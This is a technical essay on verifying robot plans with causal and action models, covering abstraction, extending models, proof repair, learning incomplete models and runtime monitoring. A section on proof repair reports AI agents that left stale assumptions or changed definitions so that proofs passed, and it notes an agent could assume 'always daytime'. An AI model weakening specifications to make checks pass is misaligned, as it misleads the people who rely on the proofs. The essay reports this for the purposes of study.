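The do-operator describes an idealised action that sets the chosen variables and affects everything else only through them. Few real actions are so precise. Suppose the controller has an energy-saving mode that slows the fan and closes the damper that lets in outside air. The right intervention is do(fan = slow, damper = closed), which replaces the equations for both variables. A modeller who writes do(fan = slow) because the log has no column for the damper will underestimate how bad the air gets, even if the crowd is recorded correctly.

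A variable can also be so coarse that "setting" it has no definite meaning. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and used diets to change it. Some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so a diet could raise the total by raising either one. A verifier with a limit on total cholesterol could approve a diet that raises LDL based on evidence from a diet that raised HDL. The variable *blocked* has the same weakness if a wire basket and a mattress both count as blocking a duct.

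One change in a detailed model can also become several in a coarser one. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) contains an example in which one variable in the detailed model has four values, each corresponding to a combination of values for two yes-or-no variables in the coarser model. Setting the detailed variable therefore sets both coarse variables.

Testing whether an action is a clean intervention on a variable is difficult. One has to know that the action affected the other variables only through that one, which is itself a claim about the causal model being tested. Inspecting the equipment helps more than analyzing the log further. For the energy-saving mode, one would read the controller's manual and trace what each output wire drives.

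### Feedback and equilibrium

Data often come from systems that have settled down, and a model of the settled system may give wrong predictions once somebody interferes. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, a doctoral thesis, examines this problem with a gas in a cylinder under a movable piston. The paper *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005) continues the work. Let W be the piston's weight, A its area, p the gas pressure, T the absolute temperature, h the piston's height and k a constant. Once the piston is at rest,

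p = W / A

h = kT / p

As a causal model, these equations mean that the weight determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the height. The model correctly predicts what happens when somebody adds weight or heats the gas. If somebody clamps the piston at its present height and then heats the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin, the intervention deletes the equation for h. The equation for p still gives W / A, so the model predicts no change in pressure. But the gas cannot expand, so the pressure doubles. If the specification limits the pressure to 1.5 times its starting value, a verifier that uses this model will certify a plan that may burst the cylinder.

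The error arises because p = W / A describes the outcome of a feedback loop. When the gas pushes harder than the weight, the piston rises until the two balance. Clamping the piston stops this adjustment. The model lacks a property that Dash calls equilibration-manipulation commutability. A model has this property if deriving its equilibrium form and then intervening on that gives the same result as intervening first and then letting the system settle. In a real system the intervention comes first, but modellers commonly build the equilibrium model first and intervene on that.

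Dash proves that some causal models lack the property. In one class of models with feedback, some interventions even make the system unstable. If somebody held the upward force on the piston above its weight, the piston would keep accelerating and never reach an equilibrium for a model to describe. Dash also simulated such systems and showed that, when the property is missing, a causal model learned from equilibrium data does not support predictions about interventions. In simulations of a filling bathtub, four causal structures were each correct, depending on the time scale.

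Automatic ventilation creates the same problem. Suppose a controller speeds up the fan just enough to keep carbon dioxide at a constant level. The records then show the same level in full and empty rooms, and a model learned from them may predict that crowds have no effect on carbon dioxide. If a planner takes over the fan and keeps it slow, the controller no longer compensates for the crowd, and the level rises in full rooms.

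Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, rejects Dash's conclusion that such failures count against equilibrium models. Some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when somebody holds a variable fixed and another for when they let it vary, and Weinberger sees no basis for preferring either. This seems right about the piston, since the model of the free piston works as long as nobody clamps it. But a safety certificate has to specify which interventions its model covers, and the plan must not contain any others.

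When the physics is known, starting from the equations of motion works better. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) derives a time-independent causal model, which may contain loops, from differential equations at equilibrium. For the piston, this method assigns the balance of forces to the height, because that balance governs how the piston moves, and the gas law to the pressure. The equations are the same as before, but clamping the piston now deletes the balance of forces and leaves the gas law, p = kT / h, which gives the doubled pressure.

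### Matching a small causal model to a detailed one

The same question arises when a modeller replaces a detailed causal model with a smaller one: do interventions have the same results in both? Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define when they do. A function τ maps every detailed state to a state of the small model. It also determines which small intervention, ω(i), corresponds to a detailed intervention i, if there is one. The detailed states that agree with i must map onto exactly the small states that agree with ω(i). The small model is a τ-abstraction of the detailed one if

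1. every state of the small model is the counterpart of some detailed state,
2. for every background condition u and every allowed intervention i, τ(M_detailed(u, i)) = M_small(τ′(u), ω(i)), where τ′ translates the background conditions and reaches all those of the small model, and
3. the interventions in the small model are exactly the counterparts of the allowed detailed ones.

The equation in condition 2 means that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same state as summarising first and then intervening. Suppose the detailed model records which object is on each duct, and τ turns any object into "blocked". Putting a television on duct 2 and putting a mattress on it both correspond to do(blocked2 = true) and have the same result. The equation fails for a wire basket, which also counts as blocking the duct but lets the air through.

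A sound abstraction only has to allow every real step, so the small model may leave several outcomes open. A τ-abstraction has to predict the exact result, but only for interventions on an allowed list. Beckers and Halpern illustrate what the list can leave out with a moving object of mass m, velocity v and height h. The small model contains only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass to 2 does not determine either energy, because the velocity and height could still give any pair of energies. The corresponding intervention in the small model is therefore to do nothing. But if the object has m = 1, v = 1 and h = 1, its energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and doubling its mass doubles both. Beckers and Halpern make the two models agree again by forbidding interventions on the mass alone. A robot that loads bricks onto a moving trolley performs such an intervention,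 so a proof in the energy model does not cover it.

If the list of allowed interventions is too short, a match between two models is nearly worthless. Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed a looser relation, the exact transformation, in which the modeller chooses the correspondence ω between interventions. Beckers and Halpern give two models with variables X₁ and X₂. In one, X₁ causes X₂, and in the other the variables are unconnected. If the first model allows interventions only on X₁, and the second allows only setting both variables to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other. A verifier could use the model without the causal link and find that every allowed intervention matched. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a similar example, in which the small model is still an exact transformation after a causal relationship is removed from it. Beckers and Halpern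 rule out their example by deriving ω from τ, the map between the models' states.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. The modeller sorts the detailed variables into groups, each of which determines one variable of the small model, except that the small model may ignore one group. In one example, 99 voters form three blocs, the voters within each bloc respond alike to two advertisements, and the small model keeps only the number of votes from each bloc. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every abstraction that matches on all the interventions of the small model has this form. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents abstractions that match on all these interventions but do not come from such groups. Checking a proposed grouping variable by variable may therefore miss some valid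 small models, though it will not admit an invalid one.

Researchers now also use these definitions to explain neural networks and to build fast substitutes for complex simulations, according to *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024). Such a substitute could serve as a world model if its predictions held for every action in the plan. A learned model is unlikely to match exactly, but *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the definitions to approximate matches. The verifier must then subtract the error from the safety limit. If the small model's probability of bad air can be wrong by up to 3 percentage points for the actions in the plan, a limit of 20 per cent requires a predicted probability of at most 17 per cent.

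## Adding variables after the proof is done

After a verifier has certified a plan for a building, somebody may install a timer on a duct or hire a cleaner, and the modeller then has to extend a model that already has a proof. The formalism affects how much work this takes, but whether the old proof still applies depends on what the addition allows to happen.

### McCarthy's river puzzle

Textbooks usually advise modellers to decide which phenomena matter before writing any formulas. In *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (1988) objected that this does not suit a database of common-sense facts, because programs will use it for purposes its writers did not plan for. Such a database needs elaboration tolerance. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy 2003), which dates back to 1998, defines this as the ability to accept changes to a representation of facts "without having to start all over".

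The test case is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. Saul Amarel's standard formulation describes a state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. A short program can search the 32 combinations and find a plan with eleven crossings. The formulation subtracts from three to get the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the far bank, so it assumes that nobody disappears or switches between missionary and cannibal.

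McCarthy listed 20 changes to the puzzle that people understand from a sentence or two. These are five of them:

| Change | What the modeller has to do | Effect on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| The travellers have hats and can swap them | add an action that affects nothing else | the old plan still works |
| There is one oar on each bank, and two people need two oars | add a precondition for crossing, and the positions of the oars | the old plan fails at the first crossing, so a cannibal must fetch the other oar first |
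| There is a bridge | add another way to cross | any number of people can cross |
| There are four missionaries and four cannibals | replace the number 3 | no plan exists |
| Three missionaries can convert a lone cannibal | let "is a missionary" change over time | every formula that uses the property has to change |

A flexible enough formalism can handle the hats, the oars and the bridge with new sentences alone, but the other two changes require a rewrite. In ordinary logic, adding "there are four missionaries" to a model with three produces a contradiction, so someone has to find and change the right occurrences of 3. McCarthy calls such edits "brain surgery" because they depend on knowing the exact form of the existing formulas.

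Amarel's digits cannot represent an oar or a bridge, so the modeller has to start again. In PDDL, the modeller can add a bridge as a new action, but adding oars requires editing the precondition of the old one. If the file declares missionaries and cannibals as types, no action can turn one into the other. Situation calculus with an abnormality predicate handles such changes better. The modeller adds a sentence saying that crossing is abnormal when the group outnumbers the oars in the boat, and the old crossing rule no longer applies to such groups. But McCarthy did not know how to write a version that tolerates most of the changes.

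Vladimir Lifschitz expressed ten of the variants in the Causal Calculator. Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, expressed all 19 then listed, using a logic called TAL-C, without removing or changing any axiom of the original domain. Each of their rules applies unless a more specific class of object overrides it. They had deliberately written a limit of two passengers into the rule for boats, so for a boat that holds three they added a new class of boat with its own limit. However, they rewrote the list of people, banks and starting positions for each variant. The variant with hats also took more work than its English sentence suggests, because the model represented people only as group counts, with no individuals to wear the hats.

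Extending a model is easier than predicting the effects of the extension. McCarthy wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. He later added a note that Joohyung Lee had found a way for five of each to cross. If an expert can get this wrong in a small puzzle, a modeller should rerun the verifier after every addition instead of judging by inspection whether it matters.

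### When the old proof covers the new model

Suppose a verifier has proved that the old model never reaches a bad state. The proof still holds for the new model if the old one is a sound abstraction of it, because any invariant of a sound abstraction also holds in the detailed system. To test this, the modeller erases the new variables from every initial state and every step of the new model. The old model must already allow each resulting initial state and step.

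Swapping hats leaves nothing behind after the erasure, since no one has moved. The old model therefore has to allow steps in which nothing happens. Lamport built this into TLA+, where a specification of the duct room normally has the form

```
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<blocked1, blocked2, stuffy>>
```

Every step must either be an action in `Next` or leave the three listed variables unchanged. If someone later adds a variable for a lamp, a step that only switches the lamp on still satisfies the formula. The modeller can then use the model checker TLC to check whether the larger specification implies the old one.

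Requiring oars only removes possible steps, so any proof that something bad never happens still holds, although the old plan may no longer be possible. A bridge adds steps without removing any, so the old plan still works, but proofs that something cannot happen may fail. To prove that four missionaries and four cannibals cannot cross, McCarthy suggests finding a property that is true at the start and false at the goal, such that every action either preserves it or gets somebody eaten. A safety proof by invariant has the same structure. Crossing the bridge is a new action that neither preserves the property nor gets anybody eaten, so the proof fails.

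### Four additions to the duct room

Duct 1 is clear and the air is fresh. The robot puts the television on duct 2 and then does nothing. In the old model only the robot acts, so the verifier has proved that the air stays fresh from then on. The table shows what happens to this proof after four additions.

| Addition | What the old variables now do | Old proof |
|---|---|---|
| an upstairs room that gets all its air through duct 2 | the same as before | stands, but does not cover upstairs |
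| a timer that closes duct 1 at night | duct 1 closes although the robot does nothing | fails |
| a cleaner who moves objects | duct 1 may become blocked at any time | fails |
| a third duct, high on the wall | the air can be fresh with ducts 1 and 2 both blocked | rests on a rule that is now false |

The upstairs room needs a new fluent, *stuffyUpstairs*, which is true exactly when duct 2 is blocked. The television makes that room stuffy at once. The theorem about the downstairs room is still true, so nothing alerts the user. The verifier will reject the plan only after somebody extends the specification to "no room is ever stuffy".

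In the old model, only `put1` could block duct 1. The timer adds a step that closes duct 1 at nightfall, and because the television is already blocking duct 2, the room becomes stuffy. The repair is easy because the timer is predictable. The robot can take the television off duct 2 before dark, and the new proof needs an extra premise about the clock.

The cleaner is easier to overlook because including them does not change the list of fluents and actions. As in the earlier example of a visitor who puts a suitcase on duct 1, the verifier rejects the plan once the model allows for someone else performing `put1`. Asking the cleaner to keep duct 1 clear would add a premise about a person's behaviour. A raised grille that nothing can cover seems better, because it makes the dangerous step impossible in the real room as well as in the model.

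With the third duct, the rule for stuffiness changes from

stuffy ↔ (blocked1 ∧ blocked2)

to

stuffy ↔ (blocked1 ∧ blocked2 ∧ blocked3)

The old model is no longer a sound abstraction, but its conclusion about this plan is still true, since duct 1 stays clear. Half of the old rule is also still true, that if the room is stuffy, ducts 1 and 2 are both blocked. The old conclusion needs only that half, so a proof that cites nothing more remains valid. It therefore helps if the verifier reports which axioms a proof used and the modeller states each premise no more strongly than necessary. A modeller who had written "the room is stuffy if and only if every duct is blocked" would only need to add that the opening on the wall is a duct.

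### Easy to extend and easy to overturn

Someone who reads the river puzzle assumes that there is no bridge, that nobody can wade across and that the boat is sound. McCarthy argues that elaboration tolerance requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which such assumptions are defaults. If a later sentence introduces a bridge, the assumption that there is none no longer applies, and the modeller does not have to delete anything.

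For a safety proof this convenience is a weakness. The proof that four of each cannot cross relies on there being no bridge. Because the model assumes this only by default, the modeller can add a bridge in a single sentence, and the proof then no longer holds. If a model in ordinary logic contains the axiom "people cross only by boat", adding a bridge that people use contradicts it. The modeller has to find and remove the axiom, which is a nuisance but shows exactly which premise the proof has lost. In TAL-C, every rule has an exception for more specific classes, so every conclusion drawn from a rule also assumes that nobody has overridden it.

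With successor state axioms, new effects are easy to add, but each one replaces a closure axiom that an old proof may depend on. A sensible compromise seems to be building the model with defaults and, when the verifier finishes, storing the defaults that each proof used. Any later addition that cancels one of those defaults would then automatically void the proof's certificate.

### The frame rule

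Some proofs about computer programs are certain to survive additions. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed, is a logic for programs that change data in memory. The formula {p} c {q} means that if p is true beforehand, command c runs without a memory error, and q is true if it finishes. An older logic had a rule for adding an unrelated fact r:

from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∧ r} c {q ∧ r}

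as long as c changes no variable that occurs in r. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, shows how this goes wrong. Let c write 4 into the memory cell with address x, and let r be "the cell with address y contains 3". The command changes neither x nor y, so the rule seems to apply. But if x and y are the same address, the cell now contains 4 and r is false.

O'Hearn's frame rule replaces ∧ with the separating conjunction ∗. The formula p ∗ r means that p is true of one part of memory and r is true of another, and the two parts share no cells.

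from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}

The side condition is again that c must not change any variable that occurs in r. The rule is sound because {p} c {q} already guarantees that c runs without an error when it has only the cells that p describes. If c used any other existing cell, that run would fail. So when there is more memory, c leaves the rest alone. A programmer can prove once that a procedure reverses a list, and the proof remains valid however many separate lists the program later uses.

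For the ducts, the goal is to prove that `put2` blocks duct 2 and then add "duct 1 is clear" as r. O'Hearn calls the variables and cells that a command uses its footprint, and the rule requires that duct 1 lie outside the footprint of `put2`. A programming language's definition determines what a command can touch, but nothing similar exists for a room. If the television raises the pressure in the pipes and the pressure closes a shutter on duct 1, no error message shows that the assumed footprint was wrong. Heat, noise, weight and electrical load also spread through things that several objects share, so physical actions rarely have a footprint that anyone can state with certainty.

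People make indirect effects harder to anticipate, because they react to whatever they notice. A resident who dislikes the television's new place may rearrange the furniture and push the sofa over duct 1, even though the resident is not part of `put2` and the robot never goes near duct 1.

One of McCarthy's variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle comes close to the frame rule. Two groups stand at different points on the river, too far apart to interact. A good formalism should let one solve each group's puzzle separately, and the combined proof should be only slightly longer than the two proofs together. The condition that the groups are too far apart to interact plays the part of ∗. The author of a puzzle can stipulate this condition. For two rooms in one house, an engineer would need to confirm that they share no pipes, and the rooms could still affect each other through a cleaner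 who works in both.

### Hidden consequences of an added law

An addition can also leave the model consistent but give it consequences that nobody intended, such as Varzinczak's example of an immortal turkey. Herzig and Varzinczak (2018), in *Metatheory of actions*, describe a way to search for them. They separate laws about states, effects, when an action is impossible and when it is possible. Their main requirement is that anything the laws about an action imply about states in general already follows from the laws about states. They call a model modular if it satisfies this and a few similar requirements, and argue that modular models tolerate elaboration better.

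A violation can arise with the third duct if no action can reach it and the modeller adds the new rule for stuffiness but forgets to delete the old one. If duct 1 is blocked and ducts 2 and 3 are clear, the robot can put the television on duct 2 while duct 3 stays clear. The room is then stuffy under the old rule and fresh under the new one, so the model implies that the starting state can't exist. A state with all three ducts clear can't exist either, because putting the plant on duct 1 would lead to that impossible starting state. Similar reasoning rules out the other states in which duct 3 is clear, so the model implies that duct 3 is always blocked.

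The model stays consistent as long as nobody records the state of duct 3. If somebody adds the true fact that duct 3 is clear, the model becomes inconsistent, and every statement follows from it, including "the room is never stuffy".

The algorithm of Herzig and Varzinczak automates this kind of argument:

1. Take a law under which an action is possible.
2. Work out from the other laws when the action would be impossible.
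3. If both sets of conditions could be true in the same state, record as a hidden law that they never are.
4. Add the hidden law to the model and repeat until nothing new appears.

The number of combinations to examine grows exponentially with the number of laws about the action. Herzig and Varzinczak expect that number to be small in practice, but another part of the computation can also grow exponentially and is harder to control.

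A person still has to decide what to do with each hidden law. In the turkey example, the law reveals a mistake, and the modeller should restrict teasing to live turkeys. In another example, a program moves along a line of integers, and the algorithm finds that the program cannot be at two numbers at once. That law is true, and the modeller should add it.

### Repairing proofs after a change

Additions that break proofs would matter less if programs could easily repair the proofs. Even harmless changes often break a proof. Mandiga and Li (2026) took small programs with proofs in Lean, rewrote the programs without changing what they compute, and checked the old proofs again (*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*). Lean confirmed each time that the two programs were equivalent, so the theorem was still true. After structural changes, such as moving the body of a function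 into a helper function, 4.3 per cent of the proofs supplied with the benchmark still passed. Between 13 and 27 per cent of the proofs written by three small language models specialised in theorem proving did.

Most of the repairs were easy. Mandiga and Li counted a failure each time a proof no longer passed for a rewritten program. Where they tried changing a single identifier, it fixed 51 of 54 failures of the supplied proofs and 58 of 85 failures of the machine-written ones. The programs were very short, typically one line for the supplied proofs, so these results don't show how hard it is to maintain a large proof.

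Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes a much larger repair. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. It groups objects by age and can collect the young ones separately. The original proof assumed that an older object never points to a younger one, which is true if programs cannot change objects after creating them. When Wang's project allowed such changes, the assumption became false, and the collector could have missed a young object that the program still needed. The new collector records pointers from old objects to young ones, and the new invariant is that every such pointer is recorded.

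OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the new invariant and did much of the repair, while Wang judged whether the invariant expressed the right property. The proof checker accepted the main theorem before the work was finished. A later audit found the old assumption still in the specification that connects the C program to the theorem, so the verification would have covered only programs that never create the new kind of pointer. Wang did not measure how much time the agent saved.

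In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), the researchers improved a definition in their paper and told an AI agent, which updated the formal definition and adapted the proof that depended on it. An earlier draft by the agent had made assumptions about a constant it had not yet defined, which could have allowed a proof of a contradiction. The proof checker accepted that draft, but the human reviewers noticed the problem.

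Agents that repair proofs can also change what the proofs are about. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project in which ChatGPT helped search for proofs about a two-tank system. A later comparison with the original outline revealed changes to definitions, assumptions and public claims. The paper calls this theory drift, in which people accept edits one at a time and the edits together change the task without anyone deciding to change it. In the duct room, an agent told to make the proof pass again after the timer is added could add the assumption that it is always daytime, and the proof checker would accept it.

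Easier proof repair therefore shifts the work from writing proofs to reviewing statements. Reviews also go out of date, because a definition can change while the theorem that relies on it keeps the same wording. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a Lean tool that stores a fingerprint of each approved statement and of every definition it depends on, then checks after any change to the files whether the approval is still valid. The same method could protect the premises of a safety proof, such as the list of causes for each fluent. But the fingerprints cover only the files, so if the owner of the house hires a cleaner and nobody tells the modeller, the tool still treats the approval as valid.

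## Planning and acting with a model known to be incomplete

A modeller often suspects that an action has an effect the model leaves out, but cannot find out before the robot has to act. For example, duct 1 may have an automatic shutter that closes when something blocks duct 2, or a robot with a half-empty battery may be too weak to lift a television. If the modeller writes such doubts into the model, a planner can look for plans that work whether or not the doubts are correct. Dangers that nobody suspects need other methods, such as learning from people who know the place better and checking predictions while the plan runs.

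### Marking what might be true

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let a modeller add possible preconditions and possible effects to an action. With one of each, putting the television on duct 2 looks like this:

```
(:action put2
   :precondition          (clear2)
   :possible_precondition (charged)
   :effect                (and (tv-on2) (not (clear2)))
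   :possible_effect       (not (clear1)))
```

Each mark is either real or not, so K marks give 2ᴷ possible complete models. The modeller can also estimate the probability that each mark is real (the default is one half). If the marks are independent, the probability of a complete model is found by multiplying together the probability of each mark's status, real or not, in that model. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the complete models in which it reaches the goal.

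Suppose that each of the two marks has a probability of 0.1. The battery is half empty, duct 1 is clear, and the goal is to have the television on duct 2 with duct 1 still clear, so that the room stays fresh. In this method, an action whose precondition is false changes nothing. The plan that consists of `put2` alone has these outcomes:

| Needs a charged battery | Closes the shutter | Probability | Outcome |
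|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.81 | television on duct 2, room fresh |
| yes | no | 0.09 | nothing happens |
| no | yes | 0.09 | television on duct 2, room stuffy |
| yes | yes | 0.01 | nothing happens |

The plan has a robustness score of 0.81. If the robot charges its battery first, the score rises to 0.90, so a planner that maximises robustness will choose to charge. Charging also raises the probability of a stuffy room from 0.09 to 0.10, because a robot with a full battery never fails to lift the television. The score does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones.

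A safety proof over the same marks requires the room to stay fresh in all four models. Both plans fail this test, although one scores 0.90. Leaving the television where it is passes the test but scores zero. Adding three marks to actions that the plan does not use increases the number of models to 32, but the scores and verdicts stay the same.

Unlike a chance event, a mark turns out the same way every time. If the robot is too weak, trying again does not help, and the planner has to find an independent way of doing the same thing. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, robots load heavy containers onto trucks, and for each manufacturer there is a probability of 0.7 that none of its robots can do this. Using robots from k manufacturers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.30 for one and 0.83 for five. The safer plans had 66 actions instead of 48. This kind of redundancy does not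 protect against harmful effects, because every extra action is another chance to close the shutter.

The method assumes that one of the complete models is the real one. If nobody suspects the shutter, `put2` has no mark for it, and the plan that charges the battery first scores 1. The set of models therefore over-approximates the world only if the modeller has marked every relevant doubt. Searching for a plan is also slow. In a test with five marks, the planner used its full 15 minutes without finding a plan that scored at least 0.7, although one scoring 0.7075 existed.

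### Learning from demonstrations

Records of successful plans can replace some of the modeller's guesses. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, learn a conservative model, in which an action is possible only where the records guarantee that it works. One way is to keep as a precondition every fact that was true each time somebody carried out the action. If duct 1 was clear every time somebody put something on duct 2, the learned `put2` requires a clear duct 1. The planner then will not use `put2` when the plant is on duct 1, even though nobody wrote a rule about stuffiness. The drawback is that some solvable tasks have no solution in the learned model.

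The method does not seem to need much data when the model is simple. Juba, Le and Stern prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) that the number of recorded plans needed grows in proportion to the potential size of the model. In twelve competition domains, their program recovered the real model from at most two recorded plans. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the guarantee to effects that depend on the state. Every plan made with the learned model can be carried out in the real one and leads to the same states. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) considers all the models that fit the demonstrations, and the demonstrations can include failed attempts.

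These guarantees depend on what the records contain. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) explicitly assumes that every recorded state includes the value of every variable. Suppose the shutter closes only when the heating is on, and all the records come from the summer. If the records show that the heating was off, the conservative model requires it to be off, and the robot will not put the television on duct 2 in winter. If they omit the heating, the learned model has no such precondition, and the robot will make the room stuffy in winter.

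Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, try to recover a predicate that is missing entirely from a model. In their example, a robot whose model has no predicate for temperature delivers objects from a 3D printer. A human teacher applies coolant to a hot object and then delivers it. In the robot's model, delivering the object without coolant reaches the same goal in fewer steps. If the teacher always chooses the shortest plan that works, the robot's model must be missing something.

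The program then searches for the smallest set of additions to the model, each a new predicate in a precondition or effect, that makes every demonstrated plan work, with no step the teacher could have left out and no shorter alternative. Several models usually meet these conditions, so the program looks for the plan most likely to work across all of them, much as Nguyen and colleagues do.

In the duct room, a technician might wedge the shutter open before putting anything on duct 2. The program could explain this by adding a fluent that wedging makes true and `put2` requires. The robot would then avoid the danger by wedging the shutter before `put2`, but it would have learned nothing about air. The new fluent would not help it with another action that closes the same shutter.

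Sharma and colleagues removed one to three predicates from two standard domains. Plans from the incomplete models failed every reported test. Plans from the repaired models passed every test, but the researchers chose the number of demonstrations to get this result. When three predicates were missing from one domain, the search went through 1,175,000 models and took about seven hours.

The method can transfer only what the teacher knows. A technician who has never heard of the shutter behaves as the robot's model predicts. The method also works only if the teacher's caution makes the plan longer or breaks a rule of the robot's model. If putting the television on a table takes as many steps as putting it on duct 2, and the technician always uses the table, the program finds no discrepancy to explain.

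### Planners that avoid changing things

Other methods are designed to avoid harms that the goal does not mention. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) counts a change to a fluent as a side effect if the goal did not require it. Its program finds a plan with as few side effects as possible by adding bookkeeping actions to an ordinary planning problem. After reaching the goal, the plan must check off every remaining fluent, with a penalty of 1 for each fluent that no longer has its original value. The plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects.

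Suppose that in the duct model with three fluents, the plant is on duct 1 and the goal is "duct 2 is blocked". Putting the television down at once makes the room stuffy, which is one side effect. Moving the plant away first clears duct 1, which is also one side effect. The two plans therefore have the same count, although only the first is harmful. Klassen and colleagues suggest giving some changes more weight, or counting how many of others' goals the plan makes unreachable. In one of their examples, a truck leaks oil that animals cannot cross. Minimising the number of changed fluents reduced the side effects from 17 to 13 but still cut the animals off from all three of their possible destinations. Minimising the number of blocked destinations instead produced a plan that blocked only one.

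These planners compensate for an incomplete goal, but they need a model that predicts the harm. If the duct model lacks the stuffiness rule, putting the television down immediately has no side effects in the model, while moving the plant still has one. The planner will therefore choose the plan that makes the room stuffy. Klassen and colleagues restrict their method to incomplete goals and acknowledge that the model must be detailed enough to represent, for example, whether a vase is broken.

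Models learned from data might represent side effects that hand-built models omit. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), point out that people who build a model by hand for one task tend to include only the fluents that the task needs. A general-purpose learned model may have many more fluents, including some for harms that the person setting the goal never considered, and a planner could then try to avoid those harms. But this person would also know the model less well and might leave more out of the goal. The model's predictions can also be wrong, and a planner cannot plan to avoid a side effect that the model wrongly implies is impossible.

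### Checking predictions while the plan runs

A robot can also discover that its model is wrong by comparing what happens with what the model predicted. PLANEX, the monitor that Shakey's developers wrote, works this way. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, store a plan in a table that shows, for each step, which facts the remaining steps need and do not supply themselves. They call this set of facts a kernel. After every action, PLANEX looks for a kernel whose facts are all true, starting from the end of the plan:

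1. If the final kernel is true, the task is complete.
2. If an earlier kernel is true, the robot carries on from that step, which may mean repeating an action or skipping some.
3. If no kernel is true, the planner makes a new plan.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes how a robot with a faulty model would push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box missing from the model, photographs it and goes around it. It finds that two of the boxes are already together and skips pushing them. When a door that should be open turns out to be closed, it plans a route through two others.

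PLANEX checks only the facts that the plan relies on. If the goal is only "television on duct 2", no kernel includes a fact about the air, and the program reports success in a stuffy room. If the room starts fresh and the modeller adds "the room is fresh" to the goal, every kernel contains that fact, because the plan relies on it staying true. The kernels then contain the facts that a safety proof carries forward by inertia, which are the facts most worth checking.

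However, PLANEX tests a kernel against the robot's stored description of the world, so the closed door counted as open until the robot reached it. If no sensor monitors duct 1, the stored fact "duct 1 is clear" passes the test every time by inertia, and monitoring repeats the assumption it was meant to check. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) sets this problem aside by assuming that new information reaches the monitor already expressed as predicates.

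The monitors and trusted backup proposed for guaranteed-safe AI follow the same principle. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, monitors check whether the assumptions about the car's surroundings still hold. If they don't, the car switches to the backup, before danger arises if possible. The backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the environment.

The fallback's weaker assumptions matter because a mismatch between prediction and observation is evidence against the model, and a fallback verified in the same model may fail for the same reason. If the air goes stale unexpectedly, taking the television off duct 2 helps only if the modeller is right about how the ducts work, but opening a window helps either way.

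Whether a monitor helps also depends on which sensors it has. Suppose the model predicts that only duct 2 is affected by the television:

| What happens | What the monitor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the shutter closes, with a sensor on duct 1 | "duct 1 is blocked" at once | the robot lifts the television off before the air goes stale |
| the shutter closes, with an air sensor only | a bad reading some minutes later | the room is already stuffy, but the robot can undo the harm |
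| the room upstairs loses its air | nothing | the plan continues |
| the television overheats, with a smoke alarm | an alarm once something is burning | too late to prevent the fire |

A sensor on an intermediate cause, such as the shutter, gives an earlier warning than one on the outcome in the specification. But somebody has to know about the cause to put a sensor there. Monitoring a camera or pressure gauge for anything unusual may catch some causes that nobody listed.

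Probabilistic predictions are harder to contradict than definite ones. Suppose a model gives a 2 per cent chance that the room becomes stuffy each time the robot puts the television down. One stuffy room does not refute the model. Two in ten attempts would be strong evidence against it, since the model gives a probability of about 1.6 per cent to two or more. But by then the room has already been stuffy twice. For a harm that must never happen even once, the monitor has to detect other errors in the model that show up earlier.

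### Verifying a short stretch at a time

The longer a plan runs, the more chances the model has to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest probability of a model error at any one step and n is the number of steps, shows how fast the guarantee weakens. For ε = 0.001:

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
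| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

These are lower bounds, and the real probability may be much higher. For example, a missing shutter is a single error that lasts for the whole plan, so it does not get more likely with every step.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system's output only for a limited time. When the time is up, the system must pass verification again, shut down, or switch to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but dividing a plan into stretches doesn't by itself improve the bound. Ten stretches of 100 steps still give 0.905¹⁰, or 37 per cent.

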